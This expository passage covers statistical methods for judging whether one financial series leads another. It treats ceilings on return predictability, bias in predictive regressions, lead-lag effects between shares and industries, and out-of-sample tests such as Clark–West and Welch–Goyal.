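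The predictors that Campbell and Thompson accept are much weaker. The ratio of ten-year average earnings to price forecast monthly returns with an R² of 0.43% on data not used to fit the model, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07. American shares had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108 from 1871 to 2005, or 0.374 a year, and even this weak forecast would have raised an investor's average excess return by 36%. Part of that gain came from taking more risk, and the calculation left out trading costs. Ferreira and Santa-Clara (2008), in *Forecasting Stock Market Returns*, got a monthly R² of nearly 1.6%, a correlation of about 0.13, by forecasting dividends, earnings growth and the price-earnings ratio separately.

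A given correlation raises the Sharpe ratio more when the returns cover a shorter period. If the yearly Sharpe ratio again starts at 0.4, a correlation of 0.1 with daily returns raises it to 1.65, because the investor can use the signal 252 times a year. The same correlation with yearly returns raises it only to 0.41. Reporting a correlation of 0.3 with next year's return is therefore a much more modest claim than reporting 0.3 with tomorrow's.

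### A ceiling on R²

Rearranging the formula gives the largest R² that is consistent with a given maximum Sharpe ratio:

R² ≤ (S_max² − S²)/(1 + S_max²)

An analyst who doubts that any public signal could lift the yearly Sharpe ratio above 1 would set the monthly S_max² to 1/12. The monthly R² can then be at most 6.5%, and the correlation at most 0.25.

The economist Stephen Ross proposed a ceiling on predictability based on investors' dislike of risk. If a forecastable return is only compensation for risk, the forecast's R² cannot exceed roughly the square of the product of investors' risk aversion and the market's volatility. With a risk aversion of 5, which is on the high side, and a yearly volatility of 20%, that product is 1. The ceiling for monthly returns is then about 1/12, or 8.3%, which corresponds to a maximum correlation of 0.29.

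A correlation above either limit could be real in a small market, or in one where trading is too expensive or restricted for large investors to act on the signal. A very new pattern might also exceed the limits for a while. But for a large asset that anyone can trade cheaply, a monthly correlation of 0.5 suggests a mistake in the analysis more than a lead.

### How long it takes to detect a believable lead

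Correlations small enough to believe are hard to tell apart from zero. For white-noise returns, an estimate has to exceed the usual 1.96/√n, or 1.96 standard deviations, to be significant. To have an 80% chance of that, the true correlation must be another 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold. So r must be 2.8/√n, and the number of observations needed is

n = (2.8/r)² = 7.84/r²

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes 784 months of data, or 65 years, and detecting one of 0.05 takes 3,136 months, or 261 years. Bitcoin has existed only since 2009. An analyst who has searched 40 lags and applies the Bonferroni correction needs about 1,650 months, or 138 years, to detect a correlation of 0.1.

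Switching to daily data doesn't help if the signal is slow. A predictor that hardly changes within a month has a daily R² of about 1/21 of its monthly R², because the noise in each day's return is large compared with one day's share of the predicted gain. A monthly correlation of 0.1 becomes a daily one of about 0.02, which takes some 16,500 trading days to detect, the same 65 years as with monthly data. Daily data do help when the signal changes every day.

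Short records also exaggerate the leads they reveal. With ten years of monthly data, a true correlation of 0.1 has only about a 19% chance of being significant. When it is significant, the estimate is at least 0.18, almost twice the true figure. A predictor's failure on new data is hard to interpret too. An earlier draft of Campbell and Thompson's *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* reports that even a predictor with a genuine and stable effect is quite likely to forecast badly for an extended period.

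### Predictors that contain the price

The ordinary band is valid for a very smooth predictor if returns are close to white noise and the predictor is unrelated to them at every lag. Dividend yield fails the second condition because the price is its denominator, so a rise in the price lowers the yield in the same month.

The finance professor Robert Stambaugh worked out the consequences. Stambaugh (1999), in *Predictive Regressions*, studied a return y that the analyst regresses on the previous value of a slow-moving predictor x:

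y_t = α + βx_{t−1} + u_t
x_t = θ + ρx_{t−1} + v_t

Amihud and Hurvich (2002), in *Predictive Regressions*, a paper with the same main title, set out the formula for the average error in the estimated slope:

average error in β̂ = (σ_uv/σ_v²) × (average error in ρ̂)
average error in ρ̂ ≈ −(1 + 3ρ)/n

Here σ_uv is the covariance of the two shocks and σ_v² is the variance of the shock to x. For dividend yield, σ_uv is negative. The average error in ρ̂ is also negative, because in a short record a slow series seems to return to its average faster than it really does. The product is positive, so the yield seems to predict returns even if it doesn't.

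This happens because the regression compares each yield with the average over the whole record, including later months that an investor at the time could not have seen. A yield above that average tended to fall afterward, and yields fall mostly because prices rise.

Lewellen's simulation uses realistic values: 300 months, ρ = 0.99, standard deviations of 0.04 for the return shocks and 0.002 for the yield shocks, and a correlation of −0.92 between the two. The first factor is −0.92 × 0.04/0.002, or −18.4, and the second is −(1 + 2.97)/300, or −0.0132. Their product, 0.24, is the average error in the slope. A yield one percentage point higher therefore seems to add 0.24 points to the next month's return, or almost 3% a year. More than 85% of the estimated slopes were positive, although the true effect in the simulation is zero. The bias corresponds to a lagged correlation of roughly 0.05, about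 the size of the real leads an analyst might hope to find.

Lewellen regressed monthly returns on the New York Stock Exchange on the logarithm of dividend yield for 1946–2000. The estimated slope was 0.92, which Stambaugh's correction cut to 0.20, with a p-value of 0.308. Lewellen argues that this correction is too harsh here. The estimated autocorrelation of the yield was 0.997, and the true one can't exceed 1 unless share prices grow explosively relative to dividends, so the estimate can't be too low by more than 0.003. Removing the largest possible bias leaves a slope of 0.66 with a t-statistic of 4.67. Whether the yield appears to predict returns therefore depends on whether the analyst uses that upper limit. Lewellen stresses that his test is useful only when the estimated autocorrelation is very close to 1, and suggests roughly doubling the smaller p-value if an analyst runs both tests.

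The bias affects only some slow predictors. Campbell and Yogo (2002), in *Efficient Tests of Stock Return Predictability*, found that the ordinary test works properly for short-term interest rates and for the gap between long and short rates. The bias depends on whether surprises in the predictor coincide with surprises in the return, so any indicator calculated from the asset's own price is suspect.

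### Slow predictors and hidden slow returns

Another exception applies even when the predictor is unrelated to the price. In *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002) treat each return as an expected part plus unpredictable noise. If the reward for risk changes slowly, so does the expected part, though the noise hides it. An unrelated predictor that also changes slowly can then match the expected part by chance, much as two of Yule's wandering series matched each other.

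In one simulation, the expected part of returns accounted for 10% of their variance, and the predictor was independent of returns. The expected return and the predictor each had an autocorrelation of 0.98. With 824 months of data, an analyst needed a t-statistic of 3.6, rather than the usual 1.96, to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. The problem is hard to detect because noise reduces the autocorrelation of the returns themselves to only about 0.1 from one month to the next. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which gives a warning when both series are random walks, is therefore unlikely to reveal it.

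Ferson and colleagues then re-examined 13 published predictors of American share returns, and seven of the 17 statistics that were significant by the usual standard no longer were. But their simulation may overstate the problem. A hidden R² of 10% is above Ross's ceiling, and by Campbell and Thompson's formula it would give anyone who knew the expected return a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.2. If the hidden R² is 1%, Bartlett's formula raises the threshold for an uncorrected test only to about 2.4. If expected returns aren't persistent, there is no bias, however smooth the predictor is.

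Searching among candidate predictors makes the problem worse, because it tends to select slow series. The published predictors had a median autocorrelation of 0.95, compared with 0.02 for 500 economic series that Ferson and colleagues drew at random, most of them converted to changes. With a hidden R² of 10%, searching 5 to 10 candidates raised the threshold as much as searching 50 to 100 would have without the hidden slow component. If researchers had collectively tried only ten candidates, chance could explain all of the published results that Ferson and colleagues reviewed.

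They expected predictors found in this way to look good for a time and then fail on fresh data, while new ones took their place. Their example was dividend yield, which became prominent in the 1980s and did not work on data after 1990.

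## Leads found between markets

Researchers have reported leads between asset prices at horizons from a fraction of a second to two months. Most are small, as one would expect if traders compete to profit from them. Some come only from the way exchanges record prices, some weakened when later researchers changed the period or the data, and some are real but too small to cover the cost of trading on them.

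### Prices that are out of date

A rarely traded share's closing price may be hours or days old. Suppose two shares respond identically to market news, and bad news on Tuesday lowers the value of both by 2%. The first share trades that day and records a return of −2%. The second doesn't trade until Wednesday, so its recorded return is zero on Tuesday and −2% on Wednesday. The first share seems to lead by a day, although investors would have valued both correctly throughout.

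This false lead is easy to calculate if the second share has the same chance, p, of not trading on any given day. Its price reflects a day's news k days late if it misses k days in a row and then trades, which has probability (1 − p)p^k. If both shares respond only to market news, and that news is independent from day to day, this probability is also the correlation between the first share's return and the second's return k days later. With p = 0.2, the correlation is 0.80 on the same day, 0.16 one day later and 0.03 two days later. The second share's returns have zero correlation with the first's later returns.

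The false lead would pass most of the tests in the earlier sections. A correlation of 0.16 is well outside the usual band of ±0.09 for 500 days of data, and the first share's past does help to forecast the second's recorded return. But nobody could profit from the forecast, because nobody will still trade at the recorded price, and a buyer on Tuesday evening would offer 2% less.

Lo and MacKinlay (1989) built a model of this kind in *An Econometric Analysis of Nonsynchronous Trading* and worked out the correlations that missed trades create within and between shares and portfolios.

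### Large and small companies

Lo and MacKinlay studied weekly returns on American shares from July 1962 to December 1987 in *When Are Contrarian Profits Due to Stock Market Overreaction?* (1989; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 1990). An index that gave every share equal weight had an autocorrelation of about 0.30, so one week's return accounted for about 9% of the variance of the next week's. But the autocorrelations of the 4,786 individual shares averaged −0.03.

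An index can be predictable from its own past even if its shares are not predictable from theirs. Its return is the average of N returns, so its covariance with its own previous value is the average of N² covariances, each between one share's return last week and one share's return this week. Only N of these pair a share with itself. If those are slightly negative and the index's autocorrelation is positive, some shares must be following others. Lo and MacKinlay found that the returns of large companies almost always led those of smaller ones.

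The lead also gave a new explanation for why a popular trading strategy, buying recent losers and selling recent winners, was profitable. Many economists had concluded from earlier studies of the strategy that investors overreact to news. A lead can produce the same profit even if they don't. If shares in large companies rise this week and shares in small ones follow next week, a trader using the strategy sells the large ones, buys the small ones and gains when they catch up. For the version that Lo and MacKinlay examined, such effects between shares accounted for over half of the expected profit. For British shares, however, Antoniou, Galariotis and Spyrou adjusted for infrequent trading and found that delayed reactions contributed little to the profit, and that overreaction to news about individual companies contributed far more.

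Stale prices could explain some of the lead, because small companies' shares trade less often. In the simple model above, an index of many shares that each miss a day with probability p has a daily autocorrelation of p. Lo and MacKinlay's equal-weighted index had a daily autocorrelation of 0.355, so for stale prices to explain all of it, the typical share would have to go untraded on more than a third of days. That much missed trading would produce a weekly autocorrelation of only about 0.10, a third of the figure they found.

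This calculation treats all shares alike, however. If half of them trade every day and the other half trade only one day in five, the daily autocorrelation is 0.16 and the weekly one is 0.24. A few shares that trade very rarely can therefore have a large effect on weekly data, and the result depends on how rarely the least active ones traded.

Later researchers also disagreed. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (1994), in *A Tale of Three Schools*, argued that earlier work had overstated the autocorrelations, which most likely came from institutional factors. Bernhardt and Davies (2005), in *Portfolio cross-autocorrelation puzzles*, isolated the effect of missed trades in daily data by comparing returns calculated from trades before a chosen time of day with returns calculated from trades after it. They concluded that missed trades had a negligible effect on the correlations between portfolios.

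### News that spreads slowly between industries

Prices can also follow one another because investors are slow to notice news from markets they don't trade in. *Do Industries Lead the Stock Market?* (Hong, Torous and Valkanov, 2002 draft, published in 2007) starts from a model with two assets and two groups of investors. Each group sees news about its own asset immediately and ignores news about the other. If the values of the two assets are related, one asset's return predicts the other's next return, although neither asset's return predicts its own next return.

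For industries, the model implies that specialists in retail shares would learn first that shoppers are spending more and would bid up those shares, while investors who trade the whole market would react later. The model also implies that an industry leads the market only if news about it is also relevant to the wider economy. Traders who watch both markets would shrink the lead, but they would not remove it if they dislike risk.

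Hong and colleagues tested this with monthly returns on 34 American industries from 1972 to 2001. Thirteen industries led the market by a month, after controls for the market's own past return and for standard predictors such as dividend yield. Petroleum and metals led by as much as two months. The market, which more people follow, led only five industries. High returns in retail and commercial real estate tended to precede high market returns, while high returns in petroleum and metals tended to precede low ones. Returns in the industries that led the market also tended to forecast industrial production, as the model implies.

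These were large effects. After a retail return two standard deviations above normal, the next month's market return was higher on average by about 45% of its standard deviation. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, just below the ceiling of 0.25 for a public signal from the previous section. Chance alone would be expected to make one or two of the 34 industries significant at the 5% level. But the returns of different industries move together, so a single accident in the data could make several of them significant at once.

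Later tests found much weaker effects. In *Do industries lead stock markets?*, Tse (2015) tested 48 industries on data from 1946 to 2013 and found that between one and seven significantly led the market, depending on the model and the significance level (5% or 10%). Chance would produce about two at the 5% level and about five at the 10% level. Tse also found some evidence that the market led industries, and that it forecast economic growth better than the industries did.

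Part of the difference came from revisions to the data. When Tse repeated the test for 1946 to 2002 with 34 industries, as in the original study, the revised data gave weaker results. *Out-of-sample evidence on industries' abilities to lead the stock market*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, used data from 1926 to 2018 and confirmed that the effect was stronger before the revisions. It also found that the years in the original study were unusually favorable to the effect.

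Industries may still lead each other. Rapach, Strauss and colleagues (2015), in *Industry Interdependencies and Cross-Industry Return Predictability*, forecast each of 30 industries from the previous month's returns on all 30, using data from 1960 to 2014. An ordinary regression with 30 predictors would fit a lot of noise. They used the adaptive LASSO, which adds a penalty to the sum of squared errors:

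Σ (errors)² + λ Σ w_j |b_j|

Here b_j is the coefficient on industry j, w_j is a weight that is smaller for industries that looked important in an ordinary regression, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty shrinks the coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. For 21 of the 30 industries, at least four lagged returns were significant. Returns on financial companies helped forecast 22 industries, always with a positive coefficient, which makes sense if healthy banks lend more readily.

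They then made forecasts for 1985 to 2014, using only earlier data for each one. A portfolio that bought the three industries with the highest forecasts and sold short the three with the lowest earned 9.22% a year. This is better evidence than a good fit to past data. But an investor would have to re-sort the portfolio every month, and trading costs would reduce the return of about 0.77% a month.

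### Customers and suppliers

A search through industry returns can find leads that arise by chance. Lauren Cohen and Andrea Frazzini avoided much of this risk in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (2008) by pairing companies with their principal customers instead of using price data to choose the pairs. They tested whether a customer's return predicted its supplier's later return. If a carmaker cuts its production plans, for example, its seat supplier will sell less too, and an attentive investor would sell shares in both on the same day.

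Many investors were evidently slow to act on news about a company's customers. A strategy that bought suppliers whose customers had done well, and sold short those whose customers had done badly, earned more than 1.5% a month beyond what its exposure to common risks would explain. Menzly and Ozbas later found a similar pattern between supplier and customer industries. Rapach and colleagues point out that this approach picks up only direct links, and mostly ones where good news for one company is good news for the other. A search through all industries can also find links like the one between oil producers and airlines, where a rise in the oil price helps the first and hurts the second.

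### The Epps effect

Curme, Tumminello and colleagues (2015) note in *How Lead-Lag Correlations Affect the Intraday Pattern of Collective Stock Dynamics* that correlations between share returns tend to be lower over short intervals. Economists call this the Epps effect, after a 1979 paper by Thomas Epps. One cause is that prices go stale between trades. Suppose the values of two shares always change by the same percentage, and each share has a 10% chance of trading in any given second. They rarely trade in the same second, so the correlation between their one-second returns is only 0.05, compared with about 0.84 for one-minute returns.

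A real delay also weakens the correlation between two shares' returns over short intervals. If one share takes two seconds to respond to the other, their one-second returns are poorly correlated, but their one-minute returns are well correlated.

Researchers therefore can't measure a lead of a second or less just by using shorter intervals. The usual way to put trades on an even grid is to carry the last price forward, which brings back the false lead from stale prices. Huth and Abergel (2012), in *High Frequency Lead/lag Relationships*, simulated two series with a correlation of 0.8 and no lead, and recorded each at random times. With prices carried forward, the series recorded more often always seemed to lead, and this false lead grew with the difference in how often the two were recorded.

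### The Hayashi–Yoshida estimator

Hayashi and Yoshida proposed an estimator in 2005 that doesn't need a grid:

1. List every change in x and every change in y, with the start and end times of each.
2. Multiply each change in x by every change in y whose interval overlaps with it.
3. Add up the products. Divide by the square root of (the sum of squared changes in x) × (the sum of squared changes in y).
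4. To get the correlation with x ahead by a given lag, move all of y's times earlier by that amount and repeat.

Here is an example with three changes in each price over ten seconds:

| Series | First change | Second change | Third change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | +2 (0 to 3 s) | −1 (3 to 7 s) | +3 (7 to 10 s) |
| y | +1 (0 to 4 s) | −1 (4 to 8 s) | +2 (8 to 10 s) |

Five pairs of intervals overlap, and the products of their changes are 2, −1, 1, −3 and 6, which add up to 5. The squared changes add up to 14 for x and 6 for y, so the correlation is 5/√84, or 0.55. With y moved three seconds earlier, four pairs overlap, their products add up to −1, and the correlation is −0.11.

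The method works because every instant belongs to one interval of x and one of y, so news that affects both prices at that instant enters both factors of exactly one product. The parts of two intervals that don't overlap contain unrelated news, and their products average to zero. The proof assumes that trade times are independent of price changes. Real markets violate this to some degree, since trading speeds up when prices move.

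### Leads of a second, and the cost of trading on them

Huth and Abergel applied the estimator to French shares and several European stock index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell an index at a later date. The data covered March to May 2010, with times recorded to the millisecond. For each pair of assets, x and y, they divided the sum of the squared correlations with x ahead by the sum with y ahead. A ratio above 1 means x leads.

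The future on the CAC 40, the main French index, led shares in the oil company Total, with a ratio of 2.12 and a peak at 0.6 seconds. For the carmakers Renault and Peugeot, the ratio was only 1.15. Nestlé, which made up about a quarter of the Swiss index, led the future on that index, although the estimated lead of 17 seconds was imprecise. To check for false leads, Huth and Abergel generated artificial prices with no lead and gave them the time stamps of the real trades. The ratios for these prices were all close to 1.

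In 87% of the 820 pairs made from CAC 40 shares and the index future, the more frequently traded asset led. Stale prices can't fully explain the result here, because the estimator allows for differences in trading activity. A more likely explanation is that traders act on news first in the markets where they can trade quickly and cheaply.

They then used the future's recent moves to forecast whether a share's midquote, the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, would next move up or down. The test covered 44 trading days, from March 29 to May 31, 2010.

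| Result | Total | Essilor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, from the future's past | 60.3% | 63.6% |
| Correct direction, from the share's own past | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| Average return per trade at the midquote (basis points) | +0.40 | +0.54 |
| Average return per trade at the available prices (basis points) | −2.73 | −3.44 |
| Same, with random forecasts (basis points) | −3.14 | −3.99 |

At the midquote, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 20. But a trader who wants to trade immediately has to buy at the higher ask price and sell at the lower bid price, and paying this spread turned the gain into a loss. The forecast was worth about half a basis point (0.005%) per trade, and crossing the spread cost several times that. Forecasting larger moves didn't help, because accuracy fell and the median trade lost money at every horizon tested.

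The lead was real, since forecasts that used it beat forecasts from the share's own past on new data, but trading on it was not profitable for someone who had to cross the spread. Huth and Abergel suggest that it could help a dealer who quotes prices, or an investor deciding when to place an order they have to make anyway.

### Networks of leaders and followers

The number of tests grows quickly when a researcher looks for leads between many shares. Curme and colleagues compared the returns of the 100 largest companies on the New York Stock Exchange in one 15-minute slot with their returns in the next, which gave 10,000 correlations per slot, including each share's correlation with itself. They compared each correlation with a million shuffled versions and used a Bonferroni threshold. Shuffling is safer here than in most time series because each series holds returns from the same slot on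 successive days, which should have little autocorrelation. In both 2001–03 and 2011–13, most lagged correlations were small, and the number of significant ones rose sharply in the final minutes of the trading day.

Bennett, Cucuringu and Reinert (2022), in *Lead-Lag Detection and Network Clustering for Multivariate Time Series*, looked for groups of leaders and followers instead of single pairs. They used daily returns on 434 heavily traded New York shares from 2000 to 2019:

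1. For each pair, measure how strongly each share's returns relate to the other's returns one to five days later. The measure, distance correlation, also detects curved relations.
2. Treat the share with the stronger total as the leader, and draw an arrow from it to the follower.
3. Sort the shares into ten groups so that the arrows between any two groups run mostly one way.
4. Forecast each following group's average return for the next day from the leading groups' recent returns.
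5. Update the groups every two months, using only the past year's data.

A strategy that traded on these forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.62, compared with 0.40 for the S&P 500 over the same period, and was almost uncorrelated with the market. Bennett and colleagues also assigned shares to groups at random 200 times, and none of the random versions did as well. The strategy's average gain was 2.4 basis points a day before trading costs. Trading shares worth half its capital each day at a cost of 5 basis points would cancel that gain. They say turnover was fairly low, but they don't deduct any costs. They also selected the shares partly by average trading volume, apparently over the whole period, which an investor in 2004 could not have known.

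The groups changed a lot from year to year, and the strategy's gains slowed after 2012. Large companies did not tend to lead; the correlation between a company's size and its share's tendency to lead was −0.15. This conflicts less with Lo and MacKinlay's earlier result than it seems to, because that result depended on small companies, while all 434 shares here are heavily traded.

A network of leads doesn't imply that the leaders affect the followers. Zhang, Cucuringu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Detection of Lead-Lag Relationships in Lagged Multi-Factor Models*, describe shares as responding to common factors after different delays:

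x_i(t) = Σ_j B_ij f_j(t − L_ij) + noise

Here f_j is a factor such as news about interest rates, B_ij is how strongly share i responds to it, and L_ij is the delay. Each factor is a common driver, as described in the section on causes, but with many followers. To estimate the delays, the method cuts each series into overlapping windows, groups windows that look alike, and compares their starting dates. If a window of one share starting on day 10 resembles a window of another starting on day 12, this suggests that the first share leads by two days. The estimated delay is the most common or the median difference across all such pairs. Using many pairs is more reliable than using a single correlation peak, but the method used this way assumes that each share responds to only one factor.

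### DeltaLag

In *DeltaLag*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed network with a neural network that chooses new leaders every day. For each share, it scores every other share at every lag up to a maximum, keeps the two highest-scoring combinations of share and lag, and forecasts the share's next return from the leaders' prices and trading volumes at those lags. They trained it on American shares from 2010 to 2018, chose its settings using data from 2019 to 2021, and tested it on 2022 and 2023. The test portfolio held long positions in the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and short positions in the tenth with the lowest.

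Returns were between 23% and 33% a year. The table compares test-period Sharpe ratios for DeltaLag, the method of Bennett and colleagues, and a simpler network that uses only each share's own data from the previous day.

| Method | S&P 500 | NASDAQ | NYSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaLag | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Each share's own previous day | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Network of Bennett and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

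Most of the performance didn't require leaders, since a share's own data from the previous day gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 or more. Leaders added about 0.5 to 0.7, the difference between the first two rows. But when the networks were given only daily returns, without trading volumes or prices within the day, the ratios from a share's own previous day were below zero and DeltaLag's were between 1.2 and 3.3. Leaders seem to matter more when there is less other information.

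Ratios this high are more plausible here than they would be for one signal and one asset, because the strategy spread its bets over many shares every day, though the correlation between the ranks of forecast and actual returns was only 0.02 to 0.03. The ratios are still very uncertain. A Sharpe ratio measured over two years has a standard error of about 0.7, and the three sets of shares overlap, so they aren't three independent tests. When Zhou and colleagues trained the network to minimize squared errors instead of ranking the shares correctly, the Sharpe ratio was negative in all three sets.

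The reported gain averages about 10 basis points a day, compared with typical costs of 2 to 5 basis points per trade. The total cost depends on how much of the portfolio changes each day. If it replaced half its shares every day, each side would sell half its holdings and buy new ones, and the two sides together would pay 4 to 10 basis points a day.

The chosen lags were also spread surprisingly evenly, with each lag from one to nine days accounting for 10% to 12% of the leads. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as the network adapting to market conditions, but lags chosen more or less at random would be spread the same way. Real leads would probably be more common at one day than at nine, because traders have had less time to act on them.

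### Social media and the direction of the lead

Investors' moods may also lead markets, an idea the Twitter mood study discussed earlier made famous. In *Market Signals from Social Media*, Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested it with much more data, using posts about the 1,500 most discussed American companies on Twitter, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha from 2013 to 2021. They removed the part of each company's signal that could be explained by the company's news and the signal's own past average, then averaged the rest across companies. Finally, they combined the platforms into two daily indexes, one for sentiment (how optimistic the posts were) and one for attention (how many posts there were).

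Past returns predicted sentiment. Sentiment was higher after the market had risen on the previous two days and fell sharply after large drops, but it did not respond to large rises. Returns rose for about five days before a day of high sentiment, and that gain almost fully reversed over the next 20 days. Sentiment also helped forecast later returns, but high sentiment came before low returns. An analyst who looked only for a positive correlation might find one with prices ahead of sentiment and misread the sign of the lag.

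Attention was high after the market had fallen, and the market tended to fall a little more the next day. The main predictor of attention was the previous day's trading volume.

Cookson and colleagues then simulated trading. Each month they re-estimated the forecast from earlier data, and each day they adjusted the share of the portfolio in the S&P 500 between −100% (a short position) and 200%. From February 2013 to December 2021, the strategy earned 4.6% a year above the riskless rate, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. About a third of the gain came from exposure to the market and to momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. Cookson and colleagues compare the 1.2 with the market's historical range of 0.3 to 0.5, but American shares did unusually well in those years, with a Sharpe ratio close to 1. The average gain was under 2 basis points a day. Trading the index is cheap, so some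 of this gain could remain after the cost of daily adjustments.

### What happens after publication

R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how quickly published predictors weaken in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They collected 97 characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. They then compared the returns of a portfolio based on each characteristic in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication.

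Returns were 26% lower in the middle period and 58% lower after publication, so a predictor that earned 1% a month in the original study would on average earn 0.74% and then 0.42%. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data snooping, because some traders may have learned of the result before it was published. They attribute the further drop, 32% of the original return, to investors who read the research and traded on it. Returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns. Returns were higher in shares that are hard to trade or unusually risky, as expected if trading reduces returns.

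These predictors rank shares against each other, whereas a lead between two series is used to forecast one of them over time, so the percentages may not carry over exactly. The two explanations still help to interpret the cases above. The gains of Bennett and colleagues' strategy slowed about ten years before their paper appeared, so its readers can't have caused the slowdown, although other traders may have found similar patterns. The industry leads look more like an accident of the original sample. The thesis extended the data backward as well as forward and found the original years unusually favorable. The weaker results before 1972 can't be due to investors reading the paper, which came out in 2007.

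## Testing the forecast on later data and after costs

Before trading on a signal, an analyst can choose it using early data and test its forecasts on later data to check for the kind of loss that McLean and Pontiff measured.

### Forecasting forward

1. Choose the signal, the lag and the type of model using only the early part of the record.
2. Estimate the model's coefficients on that part and forecast the next period's return.
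3. Move forward one period, add the new observation, re-estimate the coefficients and forecast again. An expanding window keeps all the old data. A rolling window drops the oldest observation each time, so it always covers, say, the last 20 years.
4. At each date, also record a benchmark forecast, usually the average of all returns up to then.
5. Compare the two sets of errors.

The expanding window gives more precise estimates if the relation is stable, and the rolling window adapts faster if it isn't. The analyst should choose the window and the date on which forecasts start before seeing any results, because trying several and reporting the best is another search for a good result. The later data can also serve as a test only once, because an analyst who changes the lag after a poor result has used those data to choose it.

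The usual summary is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the forecast's squared errors) / (sum of the benchmark's squared errors)

The out-of-sample R² is positive if the forecast was more accurate than the benchmark. It has no lower limit, whereas an ordinary regression's R² can't fall below zero on the data used to fit it.

Here is a made-up signal that is either high or low at the end of each month. With only two possible readings, the regression forecast is simply the average of past returns that followed the same reading. In the first six months, returns were 4%, 2% and 0% after a high reading and −2%, 0% and 2% after a low one, which gives a correlation of 0.52. The forecasts start in month 7, with an expanding window:

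| Month | Signal | Forecast | Past average | Actual return | Forecast's squared error | Past average's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | High | 2.00 | 1.00 | −2 | 16.00 | 9.00 |
| 8 | Low | 0.00 | 0.57 | 3 | 9.00 | 5.90 |
| 9 | High | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| 10 | Low | 0.75 | 1.00 | −1 | 3.06 | 4.00 |

The squared errors add up to 29.06 for the forecast and 20.16 for the past average, so the out-of-sample R² is 1 − 29.06/20.16, or −0.44. The correlation over all ten months is still positive, at 0.20. In the first six months, returns were two percentage points higher after a high reading than after a low one. Over all ten months the gap was only 0.8 points, and the earlier overestimate made the forecasts in months 7 and 8 less accurate.

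Some loss of this kind is normal. Clark and West (2006) explain in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* that if a signal is useless, a model that includes it should have bigger errors than the benchmark, because it has to estimate a coefficient whose true value is zero. With n past observations, this lowers R² by about 1/n, or 0.4% after 240 months. A predictor with a true monthly R² of 0.4%, which is respectable for share returns, would therefore only tie with the past average at that point, so an out-of-sample R² of zero is weak evidence in favour of a lead.

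### Diebold–Mariano and Clark–West

Like any average, the gap between two sets of squared errors can arise by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, treats it this way:

1. For each date, subtract the forecast's squared error from the benchmark's.
2. Average these differences.
3. Divide the average by its standard error, and compare the result with the normal distribution.

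If the forecasts cover overlapping periods, as when a forecast for the next twelve months is made every month, neighboring differences are autocorrelated and the standard error has to be adjusted for this.

This test works for two separate models, such as one that forecasts a price from money growth and another that forecasts it from interest rates, but it works badly when one model contains the other. Forecasting with the past average is the same as using the regression on the signal with its slope fixed at zero. If the signal is useless, the two models therefore differ only by estimation noise, which counts against the larger one. Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictor was useless. The uncorrected test should have given false positives 10% of the time, but in the median set it gave them less than 1% of the time, and a test that strict will also miss many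 real leads.

Their correction adds back the squared gap between the two forecasts:

f = (return − past average)² − (return − forecast)² + (forecast − past average)²

The analyst averages f over all dates and divides the average by its standard error. A result above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level, and one above 1.282 at the 10% level. The test is one-sided because it checks only whether the signal helps. In the simulations, the corrected test at the 10% level had a median false-positive rate of about 8%, which is slightly strict but usable.

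The expression for f simplifies to 2 × (return − past average) × (forecast − past average). It is positive when the return and the forecast are on the same side of the past average. In month 7 of the example, the return was 3 points below the past average and the forecast was 1 point above it, so f is −6. The four values average −1.87, so the results don't favor the signal even after the correction. Four months would be too few to prove anything in any case.

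A signal can pass the Clark–West test and still have a negative out-of-sample R². The test checks whether the signal contains any information, while R² measures whether the forecasts, with their estimation noise, were more accurate than the benchmark. The test result may interest someone studying how the economy works, but anyone who plans to trade on the signal also needs the forecasts to be accurate enough to use.

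Economists have tested Granger causality by comparing forecasts this way since Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee's 1980 study of advertising and consumer spending. Clark and West call it the first paper on comparing a model with a larger one that contains it.

### Seventeen predictors of the stock market

The best-known use of these methods is *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2007). Welch and Goyal ran the same tests on the variables that earlier researchers had used to forecast the equity premium, which is the American stock market's return above the short-term interest rate. These variables included dividend yields, interest rates, inflation and the amount of new shares that companies issued. The tests used yearly data up to 2005, some of it starting in 1872, and the forecasts began 20 years after the start of each series.

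Five of the 17 regressions were significant on the full record, and only one of those also forecast significantly better than the past average out of sample. That regression used the share of equity in companies' new financing and had an R² of 2.0%. Its advantage came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975, and chance alone would produce about one success at the 5% level in 17 attempts.

Two other results show how much a fit to past data can overstate a forecast's accuracy. A "kitchen sink" regression on all the variables together had an R² of 13.8% on the full record and −139% out of sample. Another predictor measured how far consumption was from its usual relation to wealth and income. The out-of-sample R² was 16.8% when that relation was estimated from the full record, including data from after each forecast date, but −4.3% when it was estimated only from data available at each date.

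Critics replied that out-of-sample tests have less power to detect a real relation, because they use less of the data. This is true if the relation never changes. Welch and Goyal answered that low power would not explain the pattern in their results. A stable predictor should forecast poorly at first, when there is little data for estimating its slope, and better later. Their predictors did well early and badly in the last 30 years of the sample.

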